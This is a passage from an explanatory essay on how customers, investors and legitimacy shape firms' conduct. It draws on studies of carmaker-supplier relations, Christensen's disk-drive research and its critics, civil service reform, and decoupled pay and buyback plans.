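The evidence on profits is more mixed. Bhattacharyya and Nain found lower margins at dependent suppliers after their customers merged, but having a few large customers is not always bad for a supplier's owners. Patatoukas (2012), in *Customer-Base Concentration*, found that US suppliers whose sales were concentrated among fewer customers tended to earn higher returns. They spent less on operations per dollar of sales (a company with three customers doesn't need a large sales force) and used their assets more intensively. Irvine,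 Park and Yildizhan (2016), in *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle*, found that concentration went with lower profits early in a relationship and higher profits later.

If both this result and Wilmers's are right, long relationships with large buyers may make suppliers more profitable while their workers earn less. The studies used different samples and methods, so they cannot show that both effects occurred at the same companies. Still, they give reason not to treat a supplier as having a single interest that a large customer either helps or harms.

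### Whether social responsibility passes down the supply chain

Large buyers increasingly ask suppliers about their emissions, working conditions and product safety. In 2017 Walmart launched Project Gigaton, which invited its suppliers to avoid a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, and in 2024 it announced that they had already met the goal. But suppliers report these figures themselves, and "avoided" emissions are calculated relative to what a company would otherwise have emitted. The total therefore doesn't measure how much of the work suppliers would have done without Walmart.

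Dai, Liang and Ng (2019) tested the influence of customers more systematically in *Socially Responsible Corporate Customers*. They matched 34,117 pairs of customers and suppliers in 50 countries, from 2003 to 2015, with ratings from 0 to 100 of each company's social and environmental conduct. They then tested whether a customer's rating in one year predicted its supplier's rating in the next, and whether the supplier's rating predicted the customer's.

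Influence ran only from customers to suppliers. When a customer's rating was one standard deviation higher (about 27 points), its supplier's rating the following year was about one point higher, or 1.7% of the average. Dai and colleagues give more prominence to a figure of about 8%, but for that they summed the effect across all of a customer's suppliers in the data (4.6 on average), so it is not the improvement at a single supplier.

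Customers may choose suppliers that are about to improve anyway. Dai and colleagues therefore looked at customers whose shareholders had voted on social responsibility proposals. Whether a proposal gets 49% or 51% of the vote is largely luck, so customers on either side of the threshold should be otherwise similar. Suppliers of customers that had narrowly passed a proposal scored about seven points higher the next year than suppliers of customers that had narrowly rejected one. This is a better test of cause and effect, but the estimate is imprecise and only marginally significant.

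The pattern of influence mostly fits Emerson's rule. Customers had more influence if they faced few competitors or if their suppliers faced many. They had less influence over suppliers that spent heavily on research or held many patents, because such suppliers are harder to replace. Dai and colleagues point out that innovative suppliers may also have less to learn from their customers, which would produce the same result without any difference in power.

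Customers in countries with high social and environmental standards had no detectable effect on suppliers in countries with low standards, where many people would most like to see such influence. Meeting a foreign customer's standards may cost these suppliers too much.

Dai and colleagues also looked at relationships that ended, which could in principle help distinguish accommodation from goal change. The link between the two companies' ratings did not change significantly after the relationship ended. In one passage they take this to mean that the customer no longer had any influence, and in another that its influence had not weakened. The second reading fits the result better, but a customer that picked suppliers similar to itself would produce the same pattern even if it had never influenced them.

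The results are clearer for suppliers that were taken over. When the new owner had no previous link to the customer, the positive association between the ratings disappeared and even became negative. The supplier may have neglected social responsibility during the takeover, or the new owner may not have wanted to pay for it. Either way, the customer's influence had not lastingly changed the supplier's objectives. The published version, *Socially responsible corporate customers* (2021), keeps the main finding that influence runs only from customer to supplier.

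### Carmakers that need their suppliers

Gulati and Sytch studied whether a carmaker gets better results from suppliers that need it more than it needs them. They measured mutual dependence separately from power imbalance. After 37 interviews at Ford and Chrysler, they surveyed the companies' lead buyers of 120 components used in most cars. They asked each buyer to describe the two largest suppliers of one component. About 55% replied, providing usable data on 151 relationships with 113 suppliers.

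The carmaker's dependence reflected factors such as how much of the component it bought from the supplier, how hard it would be to switch and how many alternatives it had. The supplier's dependence reflected how much it sold to the carmaker and whether losing that business would cause a financial crisis. The carmaker had the advantage in 79 relationships and the supplier in 72. The carmaker's performance was measured by buyers' seven-point ratings of the supplier against the best alternative on price, quality, defects, flexibility and innovation.

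Gulati and Sytch had expected carmakers to do better when they had the advantage, and found the opposite. A rise of one standard deviation in the carmaker's advantage lowered its performance by about 0.15 points, while a similar rise in mutual dependence raised it by about half a point. An advantage for the supplier made no significant difference.

The benefit of mutual dependence came partly from joint action, such as designing parts and controlling costs together, and partly from more accurate, detailed and timely information from the supplier. Once Gulati and Sytch accounted for both, the estimated effect of mutual dependence fell by about a third and was only marginally significant, and the harm from the carmaker's advantage was no longer significant.

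They argue, as Piskorski and Casciaro do, that pressure from the stronger firm can reduce what the two firms have to share, but their evidence comes from individual relationships. A supplier forced to accept a lower price may stop volunteering ideas or warnings. One manager told them that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run." Suppliers with an advantage over a carmaker seem not to have used it, because they were usually much smaller than the carmaker and feared losing their other business with it.

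Carmakers also give more work to suppliers that perform well, which would make the two more dependent on each other. Gulati and Sytch estimated the effect of dependence on performance together with the reverse effect, and found evidence for both. To separate them, they had to assume that a component's complexity affects performance only by making the firms more dependent on each other. This assumption is debatable because a complex part may also be harder to make well, but they found no sign of a direct effect.

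They argued that firms that depend heavily on each other come to share values and aims, and so trust each other more. But carmakers did not trust suppliers significantly more when mutual dependence was higher. The survey asked only the carmakers' buyers and did not measure the suppliers' aims. The survey is good evidence that mutual dependence makes two firms work together better, but they could do so while each still wants mainly to make money for itself.

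A carmaker's advantage over a supplier can also disappear quickly when the supplier is close to failure. In 2016 Clark-Cutler-McDermott, a Massachusetts maker of sound insulation that got most of its revenue from General Motors, said it was losing money on the contracts and moved to stop production. General Motors went to court to keep the parts coming, because running out of the cheap insulation would have stopped its North American plants. General Motors had once dealt with a similar dependence on a supplier, Fisher Body, by buying it.

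### Detroit and Toyota

For decades the Detroit carmakers bought at arm's length. They kept several suppliers for each part, played them off against each other and moved orders around to keep them compliant. In one extreme case, carmakers audited their weaker suppliers to make sure they were not earning too much. Suppliers in turn took advantage of the carmakers' weak moments. Toyota instead tended to keep a few suppliers for a long time and work with them on cost and design.

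The benefit of this to Toyota became clear after a fire on 1 February 1997 destroyed the factory where its supplier Aisin Seiki made nearly all of Toyota's supply of one type of brake valve. Toyota had only a few hours' stock, and its Japanese plants soon stopped. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) describes how some 200 companies helped to produce replacement valves, many without first agreeing on payment. Most of Toyota's production was running again within about a week.

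A supplier that did only what its contract required would not have helped Toyota. But the companies that helped could expect to sell to Toyota for many more years, and some could not sell anything while its plants were stopped. Their response shows how far suppliers can go to accommodate a customer when they expect a long relationship. Their help would show that Toyota's success had become a goal in itself only if they had no longer needed Toyota as a customer.

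Carmakers in North America now buy from many of the same suppliers, which makes them easier to compare. Plante Moran's *2026 working relations index* (2026) is a yearly survey in which supplier executives rate six carmakers on matters such as trust, communication and the chance to make a profit. The accounting firm collected 750 responses between March and mid-April 2026.

| Carmaker | 2026 score | Change from 2025 |
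|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 409 | +23 |
| Honda | 360 | +13 |
| General Motors | 318 | +8 |
| Nissan | 255 | +6 |
| Ford | 223 | +32 |
| Stellantis | 163 | +22 |

All six improved, for the first time in the survey's 26 years. But the 50 largest suppliers rated the three Japanese carmakers higher than the average supplier did, and the three with roots in Detroit lower. Angela Johnson, who runs the survey, puts this down to memories of adversarial buying. Toyota had also lost less on electric vehicles, so it had fewer cancelled projects to argue about with suppliers.

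The survey suggests that the same suppliers deal differently with different carmakers, as one would expect if their conduct depends more on the relationship than on fixed goals. If it depended only on whether a supplier had a cooperative or hostile culture, each supplier would treat all its customers alike. However, the survey measures what suppliers think of carmakers, and only indirectly how they behave.

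General Motors has been moving towards the Toyota model. In GM's *What is an automotive supplier*, purchasing chief Shilpan Amin describes making long-term agreements with suppliers and involving them earlier in new designs. He says that suppliers give their best people and resources to the customers they prefer. General Motors' 2026 score was its highest ever, but Plante Moran also found that suppliers objected to one part of its policy, which it calls supply chain "resiliency".

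### Moving parts out of China

General Motors directed several thousand suppliers to find other sources for their Chinese parts and raw materials, giving some until 2027, according to *GM wants parts makers to pull supply chains from China* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources. The directive covered cars built in North America. It mainly concerned China but also named other countries under US trade restrictions, such as Russia and Venezuela. General Motors preferred North American factories but would accept others outside China.

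The company had approached some suppliers in late 2024 and pressed harder in the spring of 2025, as the trade conflict between the US and China worsened. In April, China restricted exports of parts containing rare earths. In the autumn it halted shipments from Nexperia, which makes cheap chips for cars worldwide. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, noted that several carmakers then urged their major suppliers to find permanent alternatives to Chinese chips.

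General Motors was using its power over its suppliers to reduce its own dependence on China. Much of that dependence was indirect, since the carmaker might buy a headlamp in Ohio whose parts came from Shenzhen. The suppliers had to do most of the work. They told Reuters that alternatives were hard to find for lighting, electronics and the custom tools that shape parts. Collin Shaw, who heads the suppliers' trade association, said some of these supply chains had taken 20 or 30 years to build and that no one could undo them in a few years.

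By May 2026 suppliers were complaining that the policy took substantial resources to carry out, according to Automotive Logistics' *North American OEMs improve supplier relations despite industry volatility* (2026). Their complaints suggest that they were at least trying to comply, but do not show how much sourcing they had moved. A supplier's own suppliers may buy from China through several intermediaries, so General Motors will find it much harder to check compliance than Walmart did with tags on pallets.

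The US government has meanwhile made part of the change compulsory. A rule from January 2025 restricts some Chinese-linked software in connected vehicles from the 2027 model year and hardware from the 2030 model year (Ma, 2026, *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*). *Барьерная среда* (Российская газета, 2026), a Russian newspaper report drawing on Reuters, describes carmakers rebuilding their supply chains in response. It mentions Eagle Wireless, an Ohio company that started work in late 2025 to make replacements for Chinese communication modules.

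A supplier that stops buying Chinese communication modules may therefore be obeying the law rather than General Motors. Simpler parts are a better test of the carmaker's influence, because its directive goes well beyond the connected-vehicle rule. If a supplier finds a new source of brackets for General Motors' North American cars but keeps buying Chinese brackets for everyone else, it has accommodated one customer. If it switched all its production to the new source, at a cost its other customers will not pay, that would suggest its managers had come to see China as a risk themselves. The export restrictions might have persuaded them of that even if no carmaker had asked them to switch.

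Brooks (2026), in *GM Extends China Venture for 20 Years*, reports that General Motors' partnership with the Chinese carmaker SAIC will continue through 2047. The company seems to want to protect its North American plants from trade disputes. So even a supplier that fully shared General Motors' priorities might keep a factory in China to supply the company there.

The carmaker has also taken on some obligations of its own, entering a $4.5 billion programme of irrevocable payment undertakings in August 2026. Vimal (2026), in *GM locks in $4.5bn facility to secure auto parts supply*, describes the programme as a way to protect the company's parts supply from disruptions such as severe weather and cyberattacks. Its finance chief, Paul Jacobson, spoke in November about sharing risk with suppliers, according to De Lombaerde (2026), in *Supply-Chain Stresses Aren’t Going Away*. A customer that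 could easily replace its suppliers would have less reason to make such commitments or discuss sharing risk.

General Motors is now trying to influence how suppliers run their factories as well as where they buy. In March 2026 it began asking them to score their plants on a five-point scale of automation, and it audits some plants itself. At a plant that scores five, people mostly supervise and deal with exceptions. Carscoops' *GM Is Grading Suppliers On How Many Workers They Swap For Robots* (2026), which relays reporting by Crain's Detroit, gives the target as 4.5. General Motors says the target is not a mandate and has no single deadline, but several supplier executives believe they must work towards it or risk losing future business.

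The suppliers want to know who will pay for the robots and how they will divide any savings with General Motors. Some also doubt that automation makes sense in every plant. A supplier that could sell the same plant's output to Honda or Toyota can more easily refuse, so selling to several carmakers is probably its best protection. A supplier whose plant serves only General Motors has much less choice. If it buys the robots, it will probably keep them even if it later loses the contract and its managers never agreed with the policy.

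## Disk-drive makers and the customers they listened to

In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer companies that bought disk drives mostly just told drive makers which models they would buy next, and the drive makers' own staff decided how to respond. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, used this industry to connect resource dependence theory with research on how companies divide money and staff among projects. They asked why well-run companies that listened closely to their customers kept missing products that later replaced their own.

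Christensen (1997) tells the same story at greater length in *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He collected data on every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994 and interviewed more than 80 managers at the leading firms.

### Smaller drives and new buyers

Annual production of disk drives grew from about $1 billion in 1976 to $18 billion in 1995, but by then all of the 17 firms that made drives in 1976 except IBM had failed or sold out to another company. Another 129 firms entered the industry over the same period, and 109 of them also failed.

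Established firms led every improvement their existing customers wanted, including a new kind of recording head that cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each to develop. They did badly with smaller drives, which engineers could generally build from standard parts, so technical difficulty does not explain the failures. At first a smaller drive held less data and cost more per megabyte, so the computer makers that already bought larger drives had no use for it, and its first buyers were makers of smaller computers.

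| New drive | First main buyers | Firms that led | What makers of the previous size did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch (1978–80) | Minicomputer makers | New firms, including Micropolis and Quantum | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never introduced one |
| 5.25-inch (1980) | Desktop computer makers | New firms, including Seagate | Half had introduced one by 1985 |
| 3.5-inch (1984) | Portable computer makers | New firms, Rodime and then Conner | 35% had introduced one by 1988 |
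| 2.5-inch (1989) | Notebook computer makers | Prairietek, a new firm, and then Conner | The main 3.5-inch makers all had one by late 1991 |

The 2.5-inch drive also held less than the drive before it, yet the established firms kept up. Conner's existing customers, such as Toshiba and Sharp, were starting to make notebooks and needed a smaller drive. Prairietek was first and took nearly all of a $30 million market, but by the end of 1990 Conner had 95% of it. If established firms were simply slow to change drive sizes, Conner should have missed this change too.

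Some of the numbers behind this pattern are small. Two years after the first 8-inch drive appeared, only six firms made 8-inch drives, and four of those firms were new. The 35% figure for 3.5-inch drives also depends on the cut-off, since Conner had begun selling them in volume only the year before.

### How Seagate shelved a working drive

In 1985, engineers at Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, built about 80 prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive before senior managers had considered the project. Conner shipped its first drive two years later.

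Seagate's marketing staff showed the prototypes to the customers they knew, including IBM's personal computer division. IBM was not interested, because it wanted drives that held 40 or 60 megabytes and its computers already had a slot for a 5.25-inch drive. The prototypes held 20 megabytes and cost more per megabyte.

The marketers therefore lowered their sales forecasts to less than $50 million. Seagate needed a successor to a model that brought in $300 million a year, and its financial analysts also expected the small drive to earn lower margins. By contrast, Seagate expected the market for larger-capacity 5.25-inch drives to reach $500 million by 1987, and companies already in that market had gross margins of 35 to 40%, compared with 25 to 30% on Seagate's main products. The executives cancelled the small drive, and Seagate began introducing new 5.25-inch models faster than before.

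Some frustrated employees of Seagate and its competitor Miniscribe left to found Conner. Seagate finally shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, when such drives could hold enough data for desktop computers. By 1991 it had still sold almost none to makers of portable computers. Many of its 3.5-inch drives came with a frame so they would fit a 5.25-inch slot.

Seagate's executives made the decision themselves. At Control Data, the leading maker of 14-inch drives, management officially approved an 8-inch drive, but the project still fell behind. The company's customers wanted about 300 megabytes per computer, and its first 8-inch drives held less than 60. Engineers had to leave the 8-inch project to help whenever a 14-inch drive for an important customer ran into trouble, so the people who assigned engineers from day to day were not following the strategy executives had set. Control Data launched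 its 8-inch drive nearly three years after the new firms and never won even 1% of the minicomputer market.

Christensen attributes this to middle managers' knowledge and incentives. These managers decide which proposals reach executives, and they set priorities again after an executive approves a project. Sponsoring a product that sells well helps a manager's career, so managers favour projects that existing customers have asked for. Bower's 1970 study of how companies choose investments had similarly found that proposals moved forward when the company could not make enough to meet its orders, while proposals to cut costs or improve quality stalled.

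### Control without a demand

Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance assume that a resource holder makes a demand and can check whether the firm has met it. IBM never asked Seagate to drop the 3.5-inch drive or checked whether it had, and it probably would not have minded if Seagate had sold the drive to someone else. IBM's lack of interest lowered Seagate's forecast for the drive, and Seagate used the forecast to decide where to spend its money. Some of Seagate's engineers wanted to build the drive, but their colleagues overruled them.

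Pfeffer and Salancik had argued that groups bringing in scarce resources gain influence inside a firm. Christensen and Bower add an explanation of how that influence can decide which projects go ahead. Outside control is harder to notice when it works this way, because executives like Seagate's could reasonably believe that they had compared two investments and picked the better one.

Seagate's managers wanted growth and profit throughout, and their customers determined which projects seemed likely to deliver them. "Accommodation" is not quite the right word for what the firm did, because its managers were not acting reluctantly. Judged by what it kept choosing, Seagate's goal was to make better drives for desktop computers, but this goal lasted only as long as its customers' preferences did. Once desktop computer makers could use 3.5-inch drives, Seagate made them.

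Firms can follow their customers in this way even when doing so threatens their survival, which compliance is supposed to protect. The makers of 14-inch drives served the customers who paid them, and every independent one eventually left the industry. Their customers did not mean to ruin them and did not foresee that smaller drives would one day suit mainframes.

Profit margins could explain much of this story without any control by customers. Makers of 14-inch drives typically had gross margins of about 60%, compared with 40% for 8-inch drives and 25% for drives in desktop computers. A company with overheads suited to 60% margins has a good reason to turn down a product with 40% margins, whoever its customers are. Christensen replies that firms acquire those overheads by serving a particular kind of customer. I think that is partly right, but it is hard to separate the two explanations in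 the disk-drive cases, because the drives that existing customers rejected were usually also the less profitable ones.

### Firms that changed their customers

Three established firms managed to build a business in a smaller drive that their main customers did not want. Two of them set up a separate unit to do it.

Quantum had made 8-inch drives for minicomputers and was almost four years late with a 5.25-inch drive. In 1984 several employees planned to leave and make a thin 3.5-inch drive that people could plug into their own personal computers. Quantum financed the new company, Plus Development, kept 80% of it and gave it separate premises and executives. By 1987 Quantum's older products had nearly stopped selling. Quantum bought the rest of Plus, closed most of its old business and put Plus's executives in charge. In 1994 it sold more drives than any other company in the world.

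Control Data tried again with 5.25-inch drives, this time in Oklahoma City instead of Minneapolis. One manager said the purpose was to isolate the group from the company's main customers. The drives were two years late but profitable, and at times had 20% of the market for higher-capacity models.

The third firm, Micropolis, made the change inside the existing company. Its founder and chief executive, Stuart Mabon, assigned his best engineers to 5.25-inch drives in 1982 and spent all his time for 18 months making sure they stayed there. Micropolis had to replace every one of its major customers. This is good evidence that a determined chief executive can resist the pull of existing customers, but also that doing so takes sustained effort after the decision is made.

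In resource dependence terms, all three firms came to depend on a different resource holder. The staff at Plus had no minicomputer makers to please, so nobody took their engineers away to work on an 8-inch drive. But the firms still depended just as much on customers in general. Conner, the new firm that beat Seagate, got nearly all of its $113 million first-year revenue from Compaq, a computer maker that had also invested $30 million in it. Managers may have more control over which customers their firm depends on than over what the firm does once it depends on them.

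Christensen found the same contrast in other industries. The variety-store chain Kresge hired new management and became the discount chain Kmart. Its rival Woolworth opened a discount chain called Woolco in 1962 and combined much of its management with that of the older stores in 1971. Within a year, Woolco had raised its gross margins to about 33%, close to those of Woolworth's other stores, and was no longer really a discounter. It closed in 1982. This case suggests that the parent company's way of making a profit mattered more than its customers' wishes. Christensen chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and separate units that failed may have attracted less attention.

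### Whether the leaders really failed

The historian Jill Lepore challenged Christensen's history in a New Yorker essay, *The Disruption Machine* (2014). According to Slate (2014), she found facts in each of his main industries that did not fit his account. Seagate was supposed to be the typical victim in disk drives, but it was still one of the leading manufacturers and had bought Conner in 1996.

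Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, a defence of Christensen, treats Lepore's essay as part of a movement to discredit the theory instead of correcting it. That complaint about her motives does not settle what happened to Seagate. A better reply is that Christensen never wrote that Seagate collapsed. In his account, it lost the desktop market to Conner and Quantum but came to dominate the markets for drives in larger computers. Lepore's point is still a serious objection to the claim about survival. Control Data's exit is ambiguous too, because it sold its drive business to Seagate in 1989, and a sale is not always a failure. Neither point affects the explanation of why Seagate shelved its prototype.

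Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the wider theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. They took 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, the second written with Michael Raynor, and asked experts on each case whether four parts of the theory applied to it.

| Part of the theory | Cases where experts agreed |
|---|---|
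| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Only seven of the 77 cases met all four conditions, which is a poor result, especially as Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases as examples of their theory. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four parts, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The lawyer Martin Bienenstock called that percentage meaningless, because Christensen had never tried to explain every reason a successful firm declines.

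For resource dependence, the third row matters most. Customers could have steered a firm away from a product only if the firm was able to make it, and in 30 of the 77 cases the experts doubted that the firm could have responded. Airlines, for instance, would have needed different aircraft, staff and airports to copy their low-cost rivals. The weakest row, on improvements beyond customers' needs, concerns how a new product later takes over the main market, not why an established firm turned it down. The survey did not cover whether existing customers influenced how the firm divided its money and staff, so it cannot show how common that was.

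King and Baatartogtokh also point to a failed prediction. Christensen and Bower had warned drive makers that they were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier small drives. When an executive at Conner publicly disagreed, Christensen and Bower told him he was making exactly the mistake they had described. By 2015 nobody still made 1.8-inch drives. Firms that listened to their customers had been right to stay away, so choosing projects this way can lead a firm to avoid bad products as well as good ones.

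### Lost sales as a rival explanation

The most direct challenge from the disk-drive data concerns a firm's fear of competing with itself. Suppose a 3.5-inch drive would earn $10 million. A new firm would gain all of it. An established firm would gain only $4 million if its customers switched from its older drives and cost it $6 million in profit, so it has less reason to hurry. But it also has a reason to move early, because if a competitor is going to launch the drive anyway, the established firm will lose the $6 million whatever it does.

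*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measures these forces with a model of competition among drive makers from 1981 to 1998. The 2013 draft found that established firms had a substantial cost advantage over new ones and strong reasons to move first, but that the prospect of losing existing sales still explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between the two groups.

The cost advantage supports Christensen's claim that established firms were able to make the new drives. The 51% is harder to reconcile with his account, because an owner who cared only about profit and made every decision without middle managers would have delayed for the same reason. Christensen had argued that a drive for portable computers need not take any sales from desktop drives, and that firms brought about the losses they feared by waiting until the new drives had improved enough to compete with their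 own. That argument fits Seagate in 1985, when its staff were mainly worried about low sales and low margins. But an owner who looked a few years ahead would have expected the small drives to reach desktop computers eventually, and would have counted those losses too.

Other causes could explain up to about half of the delay, and the influence of existing customers on middle managers could be one of them. The direct evidence for this influence comes mostly from interviews with managers recalling a missed opportunity, who may have preferred to blame their customers. Established firms were also late to introduce the 3.5-inch drive, which their customers had rejected, but quick to introduce the 2.5-inch drive, which their customers needed, and this evidence does not depend on anyone's memory.

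## Share buyback plans and the rival account from legitimacy

IBM's personal computer division influenced Seagate's plans without demanding anything, but Seagate still needed it as a customer. Institutional theory, the main rival to resource dependence theory, holds that organisations adopt many policies because people expect a proper organisation to have them, even where no single party could punish an organisation for lacking them.

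Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that formal rules and departments often spread because public opinion, professions, schools and courts treat them as part of what a modern organisation is. Having them brings legitimacy, the general perception that an organisation's conduct is proper, whether or not they help with the work. Because following such rules closely can interfere with the work, Meyer and Rowan expected many organisations to adopt them only on paper, which they called decoupling. They based this idea on schools, where official standards satisfied governments and parents but had little to do with daily teaching.

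Pfeffer and Salancik also wrote about legitimacy but, according to Wry and colleagues, thought it mattered mainly when whoever granted it also controlled information or material resources. Resource dependence theory and institutional theory therefore differ mostly over how much approval matters when it comes from people who control no other resources. Drees and Heugens's meta-analysis gives institutional theory some support here, since organisations appeared to seek legitimacy regardless of profit.

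### How organisations grow alike

In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They called this process isomorphism and described three routes to it. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, explain how later researchers have measured each one:

- Coercive isomorphism happens when the state or other powerful bodies press the same forms on all organisations. Researchers look for legal requirements, or for dependence on a party that gives resources only to organisations it approves of.
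- Imitation happens when managers do not know what works. They may copy the largest or most successful organisations, do what most others do, or pick whatever seems to have worked elsewhere.
- The professional route runs through people. Managers with the same degrees, who meet in the same associations and boardrooms, take the same ideas to every organisation they work for.

The coercive route overlaps so much with resource dependence that many tests cannot separate the two theories. If a bank lends only to firms with an audit committee, both theories predict that all its borrowers will set one up.

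The two accounts differ about which organisations will comply. If dependence is the cause, a firm should comply more the more it needs the party making the demand, and a firm with nothing at stake should ignore the demand. If legitimacy is the cause, even firms with nothing at stake should adopt the practice once enough people regard it as normal.

The theories also differ about what happens when the pressure ends. On the legitimacy account, a firm that has come to see the practice as normal should continue it. This prediction is harder to use as a test because a practice can also last for other reasons, as may have happened among former federal contractors.

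### Civil service reform in American cities

In the late nineteenth century most American cities gave municipal jobs to political supporters. Civil service reform replaced this with formal rules for hiring on merit. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of how the reform spread between 1880 and 1935 became standard evidence for institutional theory.

Cities adopted civil service reform quickly where their state required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and the reasons for adopting it seem to have changed. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, and the early adopters appear to have been trying to solve specific administrative problems. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the later cities adopted civil service because it had become the accepted way to run a city.

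This conclusion depends on a correlation that disappeared, which could also happen if the later cities adopted reform for local reasons that nobody measured. Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, examine one possible reason, the political influence of city employees. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, studied 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that city and state factors largely determined when and where reform happened. The city factors included size, the share of foreign-born residents and how the city elected its officials. Ruhil's results cover early and late adopters together, so they do not directly contradict Tolbert and Zucker, but they suggest that fewer cities simply followed the others.

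Cities rarely abolished civil service once they had it. Institutional theory predicts this, but so does the coalition view, because the employees whose jobs civil service protected had reason to defend it. Governments that had not yet adopted it later had a financial reason to do so, because a 1939 amendment to the Social Security Act required states and cities to use merit systems for staff who administered certain federal funds.

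### Personnel managers and the law

Employers had more at stake in responding to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which did not tell them how to prevent discrimination. *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets* (Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues, 1993) used the histories of 279 organisations to explain why formal promotion systems spread afterwards. These systems included written job descriptions, regular performance evaluations and job ladders.

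Personnel managers had tried several ways of complying, including hiring quotas and tests. In the early 1970s, court decisions and new legislation discouraged both, which left formal procedures as the safest option. Federal enforcement was weak, but employers worried about private lawsuits. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, found a similar pattern in 52 organisations. After the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look improper, employers increasingly set up grievance procedures for non-union staff.

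Both studies suggest that organisations can converge on a practice that no resource holder specifically asked for. They test less well whether practices spread to organisations with nothing at stake, since most of these employers could be sued. Personnel managers also had their own interest in formal procedures, which gave their departments more to do. Pfeffer and Yinon Cohen found in 1984 that such procedures depended on personnel managers' power relative to unions, so the professional route may work partly through a firm's internal coalition.

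*Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), a meta-analysis of many such studies, concluded that social structure puts only weak pressure on organisations to conform. The 2007 version had found strong support for conformity through imitation, but mixed support for coercion and professional influence. Researchers often measured coercion by resource dependence, so the mixed result does not clearly favour either theory.

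The published version also found that organisations that conformed did better, both in reputation and in more tangible ways. The 2007 version found only the gain in reputation, so the tangible benefit may depend on the choice of studies or methods. Success may also make it easier for organisations to conform.

### Pay plans that nobody used

Most large studies of conformity recorded whether organisations had adopted a policy and assumed that those that had adopted it followed it. Research on American companies and their investors tested that assumption. In the 1980s pension funds and other institutional investors increasingly complained that managers ran companies for their own benefit. One remedy was the long-term incentive plan, which rewards a chief executive for meeting performance goals over three to six years. Chief executives had reason to dislike these plans because they made executive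 pay less certain.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed 408 large and medium-sized US companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. Companies made no awards under 102 of these plans. Where they did, the awards averaged 26% of the chief executive's total pay.

Westphal and Zajac then measured how much each company's share price rose, beyond what market movements would predict, in the two days up to the mailing of the announcement. About half the announcements explained the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with shareholders'.

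| Average extra rise in share price | Companies that made awards | Companies that made none |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Explained as aligning interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Without that explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

For a company worth $5 billion, a 2% rise adds $100 million. The gain at companies that made no awards was still about 2% a year later.

Every company that used its plan announced the first awards together with the plan, so investors could see when awards were missing, though they could not know that none would follow. But even a sceptical investor might buy the shares if other investors seemed likely to be impressed.

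The unused plans may also have protected chief executives from a reform they liked even less. Many investors wanted companies to stop letting chief executives chair the boards that were supposed to supervise them. Compared with companies that had adopted no plan, those that had recently adopted one without using it had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for how much control the board already had, but a chief executive strong enough to leave a pay plan unused may simply have been strong enough to keep the chair.

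### Buybacks that stayed on paper

In a share buyback, a company uses its cash to buy shares from its shareholders. Investors often welcome this because managers then have less money to waste on poor acquisitions. DuPont's finance chief told Forbes in 1997 that many institutions were pushing the company to buy back stock. A buyback plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when, and until 2004 a US company did not have to disclose whether it had bought any.

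Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 companies. The companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with a plan bought 9% of the shares available under it, a rate that would reach roughly 40% after five years. The result was similar for companies' earlier plans, under which they bought an average of 43% of the shares.

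A company may leave a buyback plan unfinished without having meant to deceive anyone. David Ikenberry, a finance professor who worked on another study of buybacks, thought that phantom programmes were rare and that most had sound economic motives, as the University of Illinois News Bureau reported in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*. The two views differ partly because Westphal and Zajac counted every unbought share as decoupling, while Ikenberry was looking for companies that had tried to mislead the market.

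In Westphal and Zajac's data, neither a shortage of cash nor a rise in the share price explains very well why a company would stop buying back its shares. Companies with higher cash flow bought slightly less of what they had announced, and the previous year's share returns made no detectable difference.

Investors' ideas of good management changed over the same period. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarises a later study by the same two researchers, which covered 860 buyback plans at 463 companies from 1980 to 1994. In the early 1980s, share prices tended to fall when companies announced buybacks, because investors took them to mean that a company had no better use for its cash. From the middle of the decade, prices tended to rise instead. The reaction kept improving even as companies carried out less of what they announced.

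This reversal is good evidence for institutional theory, because it happened across the market and depended little on how much any one company needed its investors. But the theory explains what investors rewarded better than it explains why companies responded. A higher share price helps a company raise money and helps its managers keep their jobs, so it could make the expected announcement for entirely material reasons.

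### Which companies left their plans unfinished

Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more institutional shareholders bought back less of the stock they had said they would buy, although the effect was no longer significant in their most complete model. If dependence on investors drove companies to carry out their plans, these companies should have bought back more. Westphal and Zajac suggest that institutions with very large stakes find it hard to sell. By Emerson's rule, this would weaken their power over managers, since an investor that can't sell depends on the company too.

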